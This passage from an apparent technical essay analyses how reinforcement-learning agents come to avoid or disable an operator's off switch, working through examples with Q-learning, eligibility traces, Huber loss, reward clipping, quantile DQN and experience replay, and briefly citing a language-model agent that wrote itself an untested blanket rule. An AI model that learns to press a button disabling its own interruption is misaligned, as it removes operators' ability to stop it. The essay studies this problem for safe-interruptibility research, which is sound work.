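A step size as small as 0.001 removes most of the excess, because a single interruption no longer changes the learner's preference. But the asymmetry returns when conditions change. At p = 2%, a learner with this step size comes to prefer the detour after about 730 trips on average. If the operators then stop using the switch, the learner typically needs about 690 uninterrupted exposures to change back, which take nearly 14,000 trips at ε = 0.1.

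The method of exploration matters as well as the amount. *The many faces of optimism* also describes Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a "temperature" that sets how random its choices are. The more an interruption lowers the agent's estimate for a route, the longer the agent tends to take to try that route again. After an interruption, the estimate is 90 for the short route and 99 for the other, and at T = 1 the agent picks the short route about once in 8,100 trips. Each uninterrupted trip on the short route narrows the gap and makes the agent more likely to choose it again, but full recovery takes about 13,500 trips, compared with 440 under ε-greedy exploration.

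### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists described this feedback well before anyone applied it to off switches. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which jumped on a hot stove once and would never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. A learner that repeats what has worked is biased against risky and unfamiliar options, because it stops trying the ones that look bad at first and never learns that they were better than they looked. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, much as a smaller step size does, but makes the learner more likely to persist with poor options.

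A learner can come to underestimate an option without giving it up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that draws twice from payoffs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If its average so far is positive, it draws ten more times; otherwise, it draws only once more. Its expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up with an average below zero. A bad start carries more weight than a good one because fewer draws follow it. A first average of −1 becomes −⅔ on average after one more draw, while a first average of +1 shrinks to ⅙ on average after ten more.

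Denrell proves the same bias for a learner with a constant step size. The bias appears in the two-route example when we average the estimate over trips instead of exposures. At p = 0.2% and ε = 0.1, the estimate for the short route averages 99.8 over exposures, which is correct. Over trips it averages about 98.1, which is below the value of the detour, because low estimates last for more trips than high ones.

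Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule helps less than one might expect. Denrell shows that a learner that does this is unbiased on average across the situations it expects to face. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most such learners still end up with their estimates below that average if favorable results make them sample more.

Plain averages don't remove the problem either. Suppose that the agent averages all its returns from the short route, starts there, never explores, and already knows that the detour is worth 99. It leaves for good as soon as interruptions make up more than 1% of its trips so far. An insurer with no starting capital is in the same position if it collects 1 point a trip and pays 100 points per claim. For p below break-even, the chance that such an insurer ever goes bankrupt is very nearly

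pL/c = p/p*

At p = 0.2%, about one agent in five permanently abandons the short route, which is the better one, usually because of an interruption in its first 99 trips. The rest keep to the short route forever.

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves a related result for ε-greedy learners that use plain averages and explore less and less but never stop. One lever always pays 0, and the other pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Although the levers have the same average payoff, the probability that the learner picks the safe one tends to 1. The running total from the risky lever is a random walk that moves on nearly every turn while it is positive and only rarely while it is negative, so it spends nearly all its time below zero.

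If the risky option is strictly better, the learner eventually finds this out, but Haupt and Narayanan's simulations show that the aversion can last a long time. How long depends heavily on the exploration schedule. In those simulations, the exploration rate on turn t is 1/t. If a two-route agent with that schedule is interrupted on its tenth exposure, at about its tenth trip, its average falls to 90 and it needs 91 more uninterrupted exposures to prefer the short route again. Those exposures would take about 1,800 trips at a constant ε of 0.1, but they take about 10⁸⁰ trips at 1/t, even though that schedule meets the usual condition that exploration rates add up to infinity.

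They offer two corrections. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that action, so that results from a route it seldom takes count for more. At ε = 0.1, a short-route result would count about 4.5 times while the agent prefers the detour. The other adds a bonus to each estimate:

ρ√(ln t / N)

where N is the number of times the learner has tried the action and ρ is a constant. The bonus grows while the agent neglects a route, until the agent tries it again. Both corrections restore neutrality between equally good options under the paper's conditions, though the first works only with two actions. The theorems about bias and reweighting assume payoffs symmetric around their mean, or at least centred on zero, and rare interruptions are very lopsided. The sampling mechanism doesn't depend on that symmetry.

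A small penalty can stop deep-learning agents from exploring enough to solve a task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tests agents that have to find a hidden path and fall whenever they step off it. A penalty of 1/128 of a point for each step off the path doesn't change the best behaviour, since a perfect agent never falls. Yet with the penalty, every type of network tested ended with a success rate of zero. The agents stopped falling, but they spent whole episodes moving among safe cells they had already found.

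The networks' choices were still highly random, so randomness alone was not enough. It has to lead the agent back to the option it is avoiding. Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states brought two of the networks back to success rates of 55–60%, about what they achieved without the penalty. One of the bonuses was 0.3 times the size of the penalty. Falls were common early in that task, so the experiment is evidence about what happens after a bad experience, not about how rare falls affect learning.

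Agents that learn by writing notes to themselves can do something similar. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent based on the language model Opus 5 that tried to fuse two gems, jade and opal, and got slag. In its notes for a later episode, it wrote never to attempt second- or third-tier fusions, which ruled out combinations it had never tested. This is a single case, and a written rule works differently from a value estimate, but the agent had no exploration rate to make it break its rule occasionally.

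### Why people often neglect rare losses

Experiments on people seem at first to show the opposite. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave each of 100 students three of six problems, each a choice between two gambles. Half the students read a description of the odds. The other half learned about them by clicking two buttons as often as they liked, at no cost, before making the one choice that counted in each problem.

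One problem closely resembles the choice between the two routes. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or risk a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss was slightly better, because the 10% risk was above the break-even probability of 3/32, or 9.4%. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. In the clicking group, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less than 10% of the time took the risk, as did 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least that often.

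Small samples explain much of this neglect of rare events. Students clicked a median of 15 times per problem, counting both buttons. Across all six problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Recent draws also had more influence on their choices. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain the neglect.

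The design also removes the hot stove effect, because a bad draw did not lower the students' payoff and so gave them little reason to stop clicking. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested choices in which every click affected the payoff. Forty-two students in Kyoto chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times per problem and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. In the first problem, one button always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. Neglecting the rare zero would lead students to favour the risky button, while the hot stove effect would lead them to favour the safe one.

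The students chose the risky button, which was better on average, 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Fujikawa concludes that the hot stove effect and the neglect of rare outcomes roughly cancelled out, and that the first matters as much as the second. The individual results make this less certain. Six students pressed the risky button at most twice in 400 choices. Two of them never pressed it, so a bad experience with it can't explain their behaviour, which is closer to that of the agent that never tries the detour.

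Fujikawa also observes that the clearest evidence that people neglect rare events comes from experiments with free sampling, forced sampling, or feedback about the option not chosen. In all three, avoiding an option doesn't mean learning less about it. The same is true in the second column of the two-route learner's table, where the learner sees every result. At p = 0.2%, this cuts avoidance from 46% of trips to 4%.

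A Q-learner can show both patterns in a single run. Until its first interruption, its value estimates don't reflect the risk at all. Immediately afterwards, with a step size of 0.1, it values the short route as if the probability of interruption were 10%. Which pattern lasts longer depends on p, the step size and ε.

### Rats that avoid long time-outs

Degoulet, Willem and colleagues (2024), in *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, studied much rarer losses in rats. Twenty rats each made about 6,000 choices among four holes over 41 sessions. The holes delivered sugar pellets or time-outs, during which the rat could earn nothing. At two of the holes, most time-outs lasted 3 or 9 seconds, but occasionally one lasted 36 seconds and very rarely one lasted 240. At the other two, time-outs were usually longer, at 6 or 12 seconds, but never exceeded 15.

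Excluding the 240-second time-outs, rats waited about 0.6 seconds longer per time-out at the safer holes. A 240-second time-out was 225 seconds longer than the longest time-out at the safer holes, so avoiding it was worthwhile if it made up more than about 0.27% of time-outs. Degoulet and colleagues calculate that the rats would have waited less in the sequences they actually faced if they had always used the safer holes. Thirteen of the 20 rats almost completely avoided the holes with the 240-second time-outs.

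The researchers then fitted versions of Q-learning to each rat's choices. The standard version includes a long time-out in a running average, where its effect fades. The extended version can add a fixed weight to the value of any hole that could produce an extreme event. For 17 of the 20 rats, a version with these weights fitted best, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. For 11 of the 13 avoiders, the best version left extreme events out of the running average.

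There are good reasons to doubt that this reveals a special mechanism for rare losses. A reviewer of *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* objects that the holes also differed in their more common outcomes and in how variable those were, so the 240-second event may not have driven the choices. Four rats encountered it only once during the tests, although all had experienced it in training. The researchers had also assigned the safer outcomes to the two holes each rat already preferred. The model's fixed weight for long time-outs therefore applies to exactly the two holes the rat liked least, and could reflect either fear of a long time-out or an old habit. Habit can't fully explain the choices, however, since half the rats changed about 29% or more of their choices between training and the tests.

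Degoulet and colleagues take the rats' steady performance over 41 sessions as evidence against a strong hot stove effect. The reviewer convincingly replies that the effect concerns whether an animal returns to a particular option, so a rat could show it while still working steadily at the task. Near-complete avoidance of two holes is what a hot stove effect would produce. But the standard Q-learning model already allows for the effect, because it learns only from the holes the rat chose, so the effect alone doesn't explain why that model fitted worse.

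A later poster, *Coping with Rare and Extreme Events*, reports that people doing a version of the task also strongly avoided rare, extreme losses, whether they learned from experience or received a partial description. After one such loss they avoided risky options, apparently because they expected another.

The rat study mainly shows the risk of reasoning by analogy from rats to artificial learners. Ordinary Q-learning has no fixed weight for extreme events unless a programmer adds one. Such a weight could make avoidance outlast any number of uninterrupted exposures, and neither the step size nor ε would then determine when it ended. An ordinary Q-learner can behave as cautiously around a rare interruption as those 13 rats did, but enough uninterrupted trips by the short route will make it prefer that route again.

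## What if the avoiding act comes long before the interruption?

On the short route, the agent makes its choice only a step or two before it might meet the switch. A button that disables the switch could be much farther away. The loss then has to change the estimate for an action the agent took many steps earlier, a problem called temporal credit assignment. Q-learning and Sarsa solve it slowly because they are one-step temporal-difference methods, so each update looks only one step ahead.

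### Five states by hand

Suppose the short route is a corridor of five cells, A to E. In cell A, the agent can either walk on or press a button that disables the switch for that trip and gives a reward of −1 point. Someone may use the switch while the agent is in E. If nobody does, the agent receives 100 points on leaving E. There is no discounting, and the step size is 0.1. The agent can see whether it has pressed the button, so the learner keeps separate estimates for the two cases. After long training in which nobody uses the switch, walking on is worth 100 in every cell and pressing the button is worth 99.

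On the first trip after that, someone uses the switch, which lowers only the estimate for E, from 100 to 90. The agent then makes four uninterrupted trips without pressing the button. On the first of these, the learner moves D's estimate towards E's:

Q(D) ← 100 + 0.1 × (90 − 100) = 99

The table shows the estimates for walking on after each trip.

| Trip | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
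| 1 (interrupted) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 99.99 | 99.73 | 97.57 | 92.71 |
| 5 | 99.999 | 99.96 | 99.51 | 97.08 | 93.44 |

The loss moves back one cell per trip, and each cell's first update is a tenth the size of the first update to the next cell. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that for delayed rewards in general, the first update i steps back is α^(i+1) times the reward. They conclude that the number of updates needed to correct an estimate grows exponentially with the delay.

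That is too pessimistic for this corridor, because it is meant for tasks in which the agent's path varies at random. Here the agent repeats the same path, and later updates are much larger than the first. If the agent keeps walking on without further interruptions, the estimate for A falls below 99 on the 22nd trip after the interrupted one, reaches a low of about 97.9 on the 39th, and rises above 99 again on the 68th.

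With a longer corridor, the effect of one interruption is more spread out. The most by which it lowers the estimate k steps earlier is about

αL / √(2πk(1 − α))

With a step size of 0.1, this is less than 1 point once the button is 18 or more steps from the switch, so a single interruption no longer makes the agent prefer the button. But the long-run average reduction is still pL in every cell. At p = 2%, the estimate's standard deviation is 3.2 points in E and 1.7 in A. The estimate at the button therefore responds later than the one at the switch but varies less.

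### Sending the loss back in one trip

An eligibility trace measures how recently the agent took an action. The learner sets the trace to 1 when the agent takes the action and multiplies it by γλ at each later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Every prediction error changes all the estimates in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.9 in the corridor, the interruption lowers E by 10 points, D by 9, C by 8.1, B by 7.3 and A by 6.6, so the agent prefers the button on the next trip. With λ = 0.5, A falls by only 0.6 points and the preference doesn't change. Zhao (2020), in *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, notes that the speed and accuracy of learning are sensitive to λ in practice.

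Versions of Q-learning with traces differ in how they treat random moves. Watkins's Q(λ) erases all traces when the agent takes an action other than the one it rates best, while simpler versions keep them. With four directions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes such an action on 7.5% of moves, so a trace in Watkins's version survives 20 steps only about 21% of the time. Watkins's version also erases the traces at a forced action if the software stores the operator's "stop" as the executed action, so the loss doesn't reach earlier estimates. Versions that keep the traces pass the loss back to those estimates.

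Multi-step returns, which add up n actual rewards before bootstrapping, also speed up learning. The loss moves back n cells per trip, so with n = 5 one interruption lowers all five estimates to 90. In the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues, the button is also four steps from the interruption tile. They trained their A2C learner on stretches of five steps, just long enough to link the button to the interruption.

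The drawback of longer returns is that they include the effects of any poor actions along the way. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off. Along a fixed path, the error in an early estimate is the sum of all the one-step errors from that point on. If these are independent and typically 0.1 points each, 100 of them produce an error of about 1 point at the button, which is as much as the learner gives up to avoid the interruption. A learner can therefore have a small training error and still rank the button wrongly. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found such errors building up in a neural-network Q-learner on long tasks. Tuning the learner's other settings didn't solve the problem, but multi-step returns helped.

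Xu and colleagues' own method extends a return past a recorded action only if the learner rates that action at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. It did better than one-step and fixed multi-step returns on long tasks, even though most of its returns covered only one or a few steps. Those tasks didn't test rare losses. The learner would often rate a forced stop below the best alternative, and the loss would then stay out of its estimates for earlier actions, as it does with Watkins's traces.

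### Whole-episode returns

Instead of bootstrapping, Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode ends and use its entire return as the target for every action in it. After an interrupted trip, the target is 0 in all five cells, and it would be 0 in every cell of a longer corridor.

This links the button to the outcome immediately, but it also links everything else the agent did. Valenzano and McIlraith, in *Eligibility Traces*, give the example of an agent that loses 1,000 points when it falls off a cliff. A Monte Carlo learner includes that loss in the return of every state on the path, even those where the agent moved sensibly. *SpikeCredit* (2026) makes the general point that many step-by-step explanations fit the same delayed outcome. The learner needs repeated trips to separate them.

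Monte Carlo returns also include noise unrelated to the interruptions. Suppose the agent earns its 100 points over 50 steps after the switch, and each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 5. At p = 2%, this noise adds about 1,225 to the variance of the return, while the interruptions contribute only 196. The learner therefore needs about seven times as many trips to estimate the return as precisely as it would without the noise.

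Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose moving the reward to the steps responsible for it. They train a network to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions, then reward each step by how much it changes the prediction. In the corridor at p = 2%, pressing the button raises the chance of finishing from 98% to 100%, so an accurate predictor would immediately credit the press with 2 points, more than the 1 point deducted for pressing. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, the method was much faster than Monte Carlo learning and TD(λ). The method removes the delay, but interruptions are still rare, and the predictor has to learn the difference between 98% and 100% from the ones that occur.

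### How rarity and delay combine

In the five-cell corridor, the learning time is the wait for an interruption plus the time needed to pass its effect back to the button. At p = 0.1%, the first interruption comes after 1,000 exposures on average, and a one-step learner with α = 0.1 then needs 22 more trips to prefer the button, so most of the time is spent waiting. With α = 0.001, the effect takes about 5,000 trips on average to reach the button, so passing it back can take longer than waiting for the interruption.

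Many deep-learning agents store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. This lets them pass the loss back to earlier steps without making new trips, but it can't shorten the wait for the first interruption.

Discounting is a separate obstacle because it multiplies the loss at the button by γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this raises the break-even probability from 1% to about 1.65% for a button 50 steps before the switch. If interruptions occur on 2% of trips, pressing is worthwhile up to 68 steps before the switch, but not at 69. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) criticises discounting for giving nearby actions more credit whether or not they mattered, and warns that the signal for distant decisions may become too weak to recover. But at 69 steps in this example, even a learner with perfect estimates would not press the button, because pressing it reduces the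 discounted return.

### Learning from other trips' interruptions

Bootstrapping takes extra passes, but it also lets the learner use an interruption from one trip to update its estimates on later trips. On the fifth trip in the table, the estimate for A fell although nobody interrupted that trip. An action's estimate can fall this way even if no interruption has ever followed that action.

Suppose 20 entrances, each with its own button, lead into the same corridor, and the agent makes 50 trips from each without pressing any button. At p = 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of the trips from a given entrance is interrupted. In that case, a Monte Carlo learner would still value walking on from that entrance at 100. A bootstrapping learner combines all 1,000 trips, with about 20 interruptions, into one estimate for the corridor. Once this estimate settles near 98 and the learner passes it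 back to the entrances, every button looks worth pressing.

In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) quantify this benefit by comparing Monte Carlo averages with a temporal-difference method that fits its estimates to a whole batch of recorded trips. With enough data, the ratio of the temporal-difference method's mean squared error to the Monte Carlo error equals a weighted average, over later states, of the share of each state's visits that came through the starting state. For the 20 entrances, the ratio is 1/20. If paths from different starting states never meet, the ratio is 1 and bootstrapping has no statistical advantage.

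The advantage can be even larger when the learner compares two actions. The agent reaches the same states after the switch whether or not it has pressed the button, and a bootstrapping learner uses the same estimates for them. Errors in those estimates cancel when the learner compares pressing with walking on. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the error in such a comparison depends on how long the two paths take to cross rather than how long the task lasts. In a simulated task with 120 steps and five possible states at each, the temporal-difference method's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller for single values and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two values.

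### Rare events made of common steps

Temporal-difference learning can sometimes estimate an event's probability from far less data than it would take to see the event happen. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) study a system that moves at random among n states under a fixed policy. They use least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), which finds the values that agree with all the recorded transitions at once. In *The optimal unbiased value estimator*, Grünewälder and Obermayer (2010) show that LSTD is the best possible unbiased estimator when the system can never return to an earlier state.

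In Cheng and Weare's experiments, the states form a line, and the system moves only between neighbours and tends to linger near the middle and the two ends. Cheng and Weare estimate how long it takes to reach an end, and how likely it is to reach the far end before the near one. As n grows from 20 to 80, the longest times grow and the smallest probabilities shrink exponentially. Monte Carlo estimates need complete journeys, and their squared error, relative to the true value, also grows exponentially. LSTD needs only single moves, and its error grows more slowly than n³. Cheng and Weare prove that LSTD's error grows no faster than n³ for a broad class of systems.

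A simpler example shows why this is possible. Suppose an interruption takes ten stages, each of which follows the previous one with probability 1/5. All ten occur about once in 10 million attempts. But 400 observations of each stage give an estimate of its probability with a typical error of 10%. Multiplying the ten estimates gives the overall probability with a typical error of about a third, from 4,000 observations in total.

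The result depends on strong conditions. The recorded moves must start from every state reasonably often. When Cheng and Weare instead drew the starting states in proportion to how often the system visits them, LSTD's error grew exponentially too, and at n = 80 it usually produced no estimate. Common moves must also connect all the states, and long jumps must be very unlikely. The result doesn't cover learners that update after each step, such as Q-learning. Cheng and Weare say such updates converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

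An operator who walks towards the robot, lifts a cover and presses a switch might produce the kind of common, visible stages that the result requires. A single random stop without warning doesn't. In Cheng and Weare's bound on the relative squared error, each pair of states contributes at most

S / (μQ²)

for one-step LSTD when all the reward comes at the end. S is the probability of moving directly from one state to the other. Q is the probability of getting there by any path before returning to the first state or ending the run, and μ is the share of recorded moves that start from the first state. If a sudden jump is the only way to the stopped state, S and Q both equal p, and the contribution is 1/(μp). The bound therefore grows in proportion to 1/p, and the learner has no shortcut to estimating p except by counting stops. It can still combine stops from all 20 entrances, but it needs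 as many exposures at the switch as before.

### When the agent can't see whether it has pressed the button

All of this assumes that the learner has separate estimates for the corridor with the switch enabled and with it disabled. This is an example of the Markov property, which, as Zhao explains, requires a state to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the agent can't see or remember whether it has pressed the button, the two cases share one estimate.

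Suppose someone uses the switch on 60% of trips unless the agent has disabled it, and the agent presses the button half the time. The corridor is worth 100 after a press and 40 otherwise, so the shared estimate settles at 70. In cell A, a one-step learner values walking on at 70 and pressing at 69, although their true values are 40 and 99. Pressing appears 1 point worse whatever p is and however long training lasts. The updates include the full effect of the interruptions, but the learner never credits the button for preventing them.

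A Monte Carlo learner doesn't have this problem. It averages the returns after pressing and after walking on separately, so it can learn that the button is worth pressing. With traces that the learner never cuts, the result is in between. A fraction λᵏ of the benefit reaches the button, and pressing looks better only if

λᵏpL > c

With λ = 0.9, the break-even probability rises from 1% to about 1.5% if the button comes four steps before the switch, and to about 8% if it comes 20 steps before.

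Cheikhi and Russo describe the same danger with web pages. If 100 pages lead to one checkout page, a shared checkout estimate uses the data efficiently, but it is wrong if the page a customer came from affects whether they buy. Separate estimates for each page would remove the error but lose the benefit of combining the data. In the corridor, the learner should ignore which entrance the agent used but keep track of the button.

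Hiding the button's state from the agent may not stop it from learning to press. Riedl and Harrison point out that hiding a stop button from an agent's sensors doesn't work, because the agent may infer from other observations that the stop button exists. Other observations could also reveal whether the agent has disabled the switch. If pressing the button in cell A also closes a door visible from the corridor, for example, the learner again has separate estimates for the two cases.

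## How do neural-network value learners distort a rare loss?

A table needs a separate entry for every state and action, which is impractical when the agent observes camera images or a game screen. Deep learners instead compute their estimates with a neural network. A well-known example is the deep Q-network (DQN), the version of Q-learning in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Sudden large errors can destabilise a network, so designers limit their size. Designers also store experience so that the network can train on it several times. Both measures change how much a rare interruption affects the estimates, because the interruption causes a large error and appears in very little of the stored experience.

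### Why a large error may count as a small one

Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty for wrong estimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, point out that an estimate minimises the squared error when it equals the mean of its targets, and the absolute error when it equals their median. The median return of the short route is 100 whenever p is below 50%, so a learner that minimised the absolute error would ignore any interruption rarer than that.

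Many deep learners use a compromise called the Huber loss. ("Loss" here means the penalty for a wrong estimate, not the points an interruption costs.) For an error u and a threshold κ, it is

½u², if |u| ≤ κ

κ(|u| − ½κ), otherwise

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) note in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* that DQN's error clipping is equivalent to a Huber loss with κ = 1.

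With this penalty, the correction to an estimate grows with the error only up to κ. Suppose the estimate for the short route is D points below 100. An uninterrupted trip pulls it up in proportion to D. An interrupted trip pulls it down in proportion to κ, although the error is nearly 100. The two balance when (1 − p)D = pκ, which gives

D = κp/(1 − p)

The interruption loss L has dropped out, so with κ = 1 and p = 2%, the estimate falls by 0.02 points instead of 2, and a larger L would not lower it further. The estimate falls by more than the 1 point lost by taking the detour only when p exceeds 50%, so the break-even probability rises from 1% to 50%. Just above 50%, the estimate drops from about 99 to about 1, and at exactly 50% any estimate between those values is balanced. The off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues would be an awkward test for such a learner because it interrupts half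 of all crossings.

A single interruption also has less effect. At a step size of 0.1, it lowers the estimate by 0.1 points instead of 10, so it no longer reverses the agent's preference.

This calculation is exact for the two-route example because there is no later estimate to bootstrap from. Patterson, Liao and White (2022) say in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* that what DQN's estimates converge to in general is an open question. They attribute the difficulty to the way DQN applies the Huber function to each individual error. Their method applies it to the average error in each state. When values are stored in a table, this has the same solution as the squared error, so p* would stay at 1%.

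Patterson and colleagues also explain why designers might want to mute large errors. An agent walking along a cliff only has to know that stepping off is worse than walking on, not by how much. That argument is good when the fall is certain, but if a loss occurs on 2% of trips, its size determines whether the risk is worth taking.

### Scaling, clipping and squashing

The threshold κ is in the same units as the reward, so its effect depends on how the designers scale the reward. As long as κ is between c and L − c, the break-even probability is

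c/(c + κ)

Dividing every reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying κ by 10, and it lowers the break-even probability from 50% to 9.1%. Dividing by 100 brings every error within the squared part of the loss and restores the correct 1%. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues, 2024) observes that designers often choose the threshold κ by rule of thumb, and proposes setting it from the amount of noise in the estimates. This is meant to make learning more robust to outliers, but in the two-route example the outliers are the interruptions.

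DQN also clips rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (*Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016) explain that the agent then maximises how often it is rewarded rather than how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost worth 1,600 points counts the same as any other positive reward. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes such an agent as "blind to large reward events" and gives bowling and skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

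What clipping does to an interruption depends on how the loss arises:

- If an interruption brings an explicit penalty of 100 points and the agent then carries on as before, clipping reduces L to 1. With an avoidance cost of 1, p* becomes 100%, and avoidance never pays.
- If the agent earns 1 point per step and the interruption ends the run, clipping changes nothing. No single reward exceeds 1, and at γ = 0.99 the agent still misses about 100 points.
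- If each route pays in one lump, as in the two-route example, clipping turns both 100 and 99 into 1. The detour then costs nothing, and any interruption at all makes it the better route.

However, DQN clips errors as well as rewards, and a permanent stop produces one large error because the agent loses all future reward. For the agent that earns 1 point per step and has a 0.1% chance per step of being stopped permanently, the risk should reduce the value of continuing by 9% at γ = 0.99. With errors clipped at κ = 1, solving the same balance for a single state gives a reduction of only 0.1%, whatever the discount factor, so such a learner would give up hardly any reward for safety.

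Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, leave the rewards alone and compress the values instead. Their network learns h(Q), where

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This turns 100 into about 10.05 and 99 into 9.99. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this kind of compression had become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari games. Pohlen and colleagues prove that it preserves the best behaviour if h is a straight line or the environment is deterministic, but here h is curved and a random interruption makes the environment non-deterministic.

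In the two-route example, compression makes the learner more cautious. It shrinks the 1-point difference between the routes by a larger factor than the difference between 100 and 0, so with a squared error p* falls to 0.6%. If we first subtract 100 from every return, so that the routes earn 0 and −1 and an interruption earns −100, p* rises to 4.2%. The subtraction doesn't change the correct choice, but the learner treats a missed reward differently from an equal penalty.

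| What the learner minimises | Break-even probability in the two-route example |
|---|---:|
| Squared error | 1% |
| Huber loss, κ = 1 | 50% |
| Huber loss, κ = 1, rewards divided by 10 | 9.1% |
| Huber loss, κ = 1, rewards divided by 100 | 1% |
| Squared error on compressed values | 0.6% |
| Huber loss, κ = 1, on compressed values | 5.6% |

The last row combines the two methods, as Pohlen and colleagues do.

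van Hasselt and colleagues propose a gentler alternative, Pop-Art, which keeps rescaling the targets to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Rescaling of this kind preserves the ratio of c to L, so with a squared error it leaves p* at 1%. It also limits the shock of a first interruption. If the running mean and variance change by a fraction of 0.0001 per update, no rescaled target can be larger than 100. An interruption after a long run of identical returns comes out at about −100 whatever its original size.

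### Events below the lowest quantile

Some deep learners estimate the whole distribution of returns. The quantile-regression DQN of Dabney and colleagues represents it by N numbers, each standing for an equal share of the probability. They are estimates of the quantiles at

1/(2N), 3/(2N), 5/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest average over these quantiles. Dabney and colleagues tried values of N from 10 to 200 and settled on 200, which puts the lowest quantile at 0.25%. If someone uses the switch on less than 0.25% of trips, every quantile of the short route's return is 100, and so is their average.

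The floor does little harm in the running example, where p* is 1%. Between 0.75% and 1.25%, two of the 200 numbers are at 0, the average is 99, and the routes tie. But if the loss is 10,000 points, p* is 0.01%. At p = 0.2%, a trip by the short route loses 20 points on average, but the learner's estimate includes none of that loss. At 0.3%, one number drops by 10,000 and the estimate falls by 50 points, while the true average loss is 30 points.

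This agrees with a bound by Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*. For N quantiles and rewards within a range R, the final error in the average is at most

R / (2N(1 − γ)²)

For an undiscounted trip with a range of 10,000 and N = 200, this is 25 points, almost exactly what the learner misses when p is just under 0.25%. Bootstrapping can make the error much larger, because each update discards a little more of the distribution.

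In practice, events rarer than the floor can still slightly lower the lowest numbers, because Dabney and colleagues smooth the quantile penalty with a Huber threshold of 1. At p = 0.1% and L = 100, the lowest number falls by about 0.4 points, and the average of all 200 falls by 0.006 when it should fall by 0.1. The smoothed version did better than the unsmoothed one on 57 Atari games, with a median score of 211% of the human level against 199%, but those scores are weak evidence of how either version handles rare losses.

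Without smoothing, the updates depend only on whether a return is above or below each number, not on how far away it is. If an interruption can move a number by at most 0.1 points, then at p = 2% the average takes about 50,000 trips to fall below 99. With a larger step, it would take fewer trips. Rowland and colleagues find that these updates often estimate average returns better than ordinary temporal-difference learning when the environment is random, and much worse when it is deterministic. The random rewards in their comparison were normally or exponentially distributed, so they didn't include a rare, enormous loss.

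Other designs avoid the fixed floor. C51, an earlier method that Dabney and colleagues compare with theirs, keeps a fixed set of possible returns and learns their probabilities, so it can represent a 0.1% chance of zero. But it needs preset limits on the return and can't represent a loss beyond them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes IQN, a network that takes the quantile level as an input, so it can estimate any quantile.

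Every design still has little data on the rare loss. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, show that estimates of extreme quantiles have high variance when few returns fall near them. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the tail of the returns and extrapolate from it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, apply a similar idea to neural networks that hedge financial risks. Their networks lost less in extreme scenarios than networks trained on the observed tail alone, and behaved much the same in normal markets. Large market losses vary in size, so moderate ones carry information about severe ones, but a switch that deducts either 100 points or nothing produces no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

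### What the replay memory contains

DQN keeps its last million transitions in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, using each transition about eight times (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015, *Prioritized Experience Replay*). One interruption therefore produces about eight updates instead of one.

A smaller memory may contain no interruptions. If it holds 10,000 steps and the agent passes the switch once every ten steps, it covers 1,000 exposures. At p = 1/10,000, it contains 0.1 interruptions on average, and about 90% of the time it contains none. A million-step memory would contain about ten interruptions on average.

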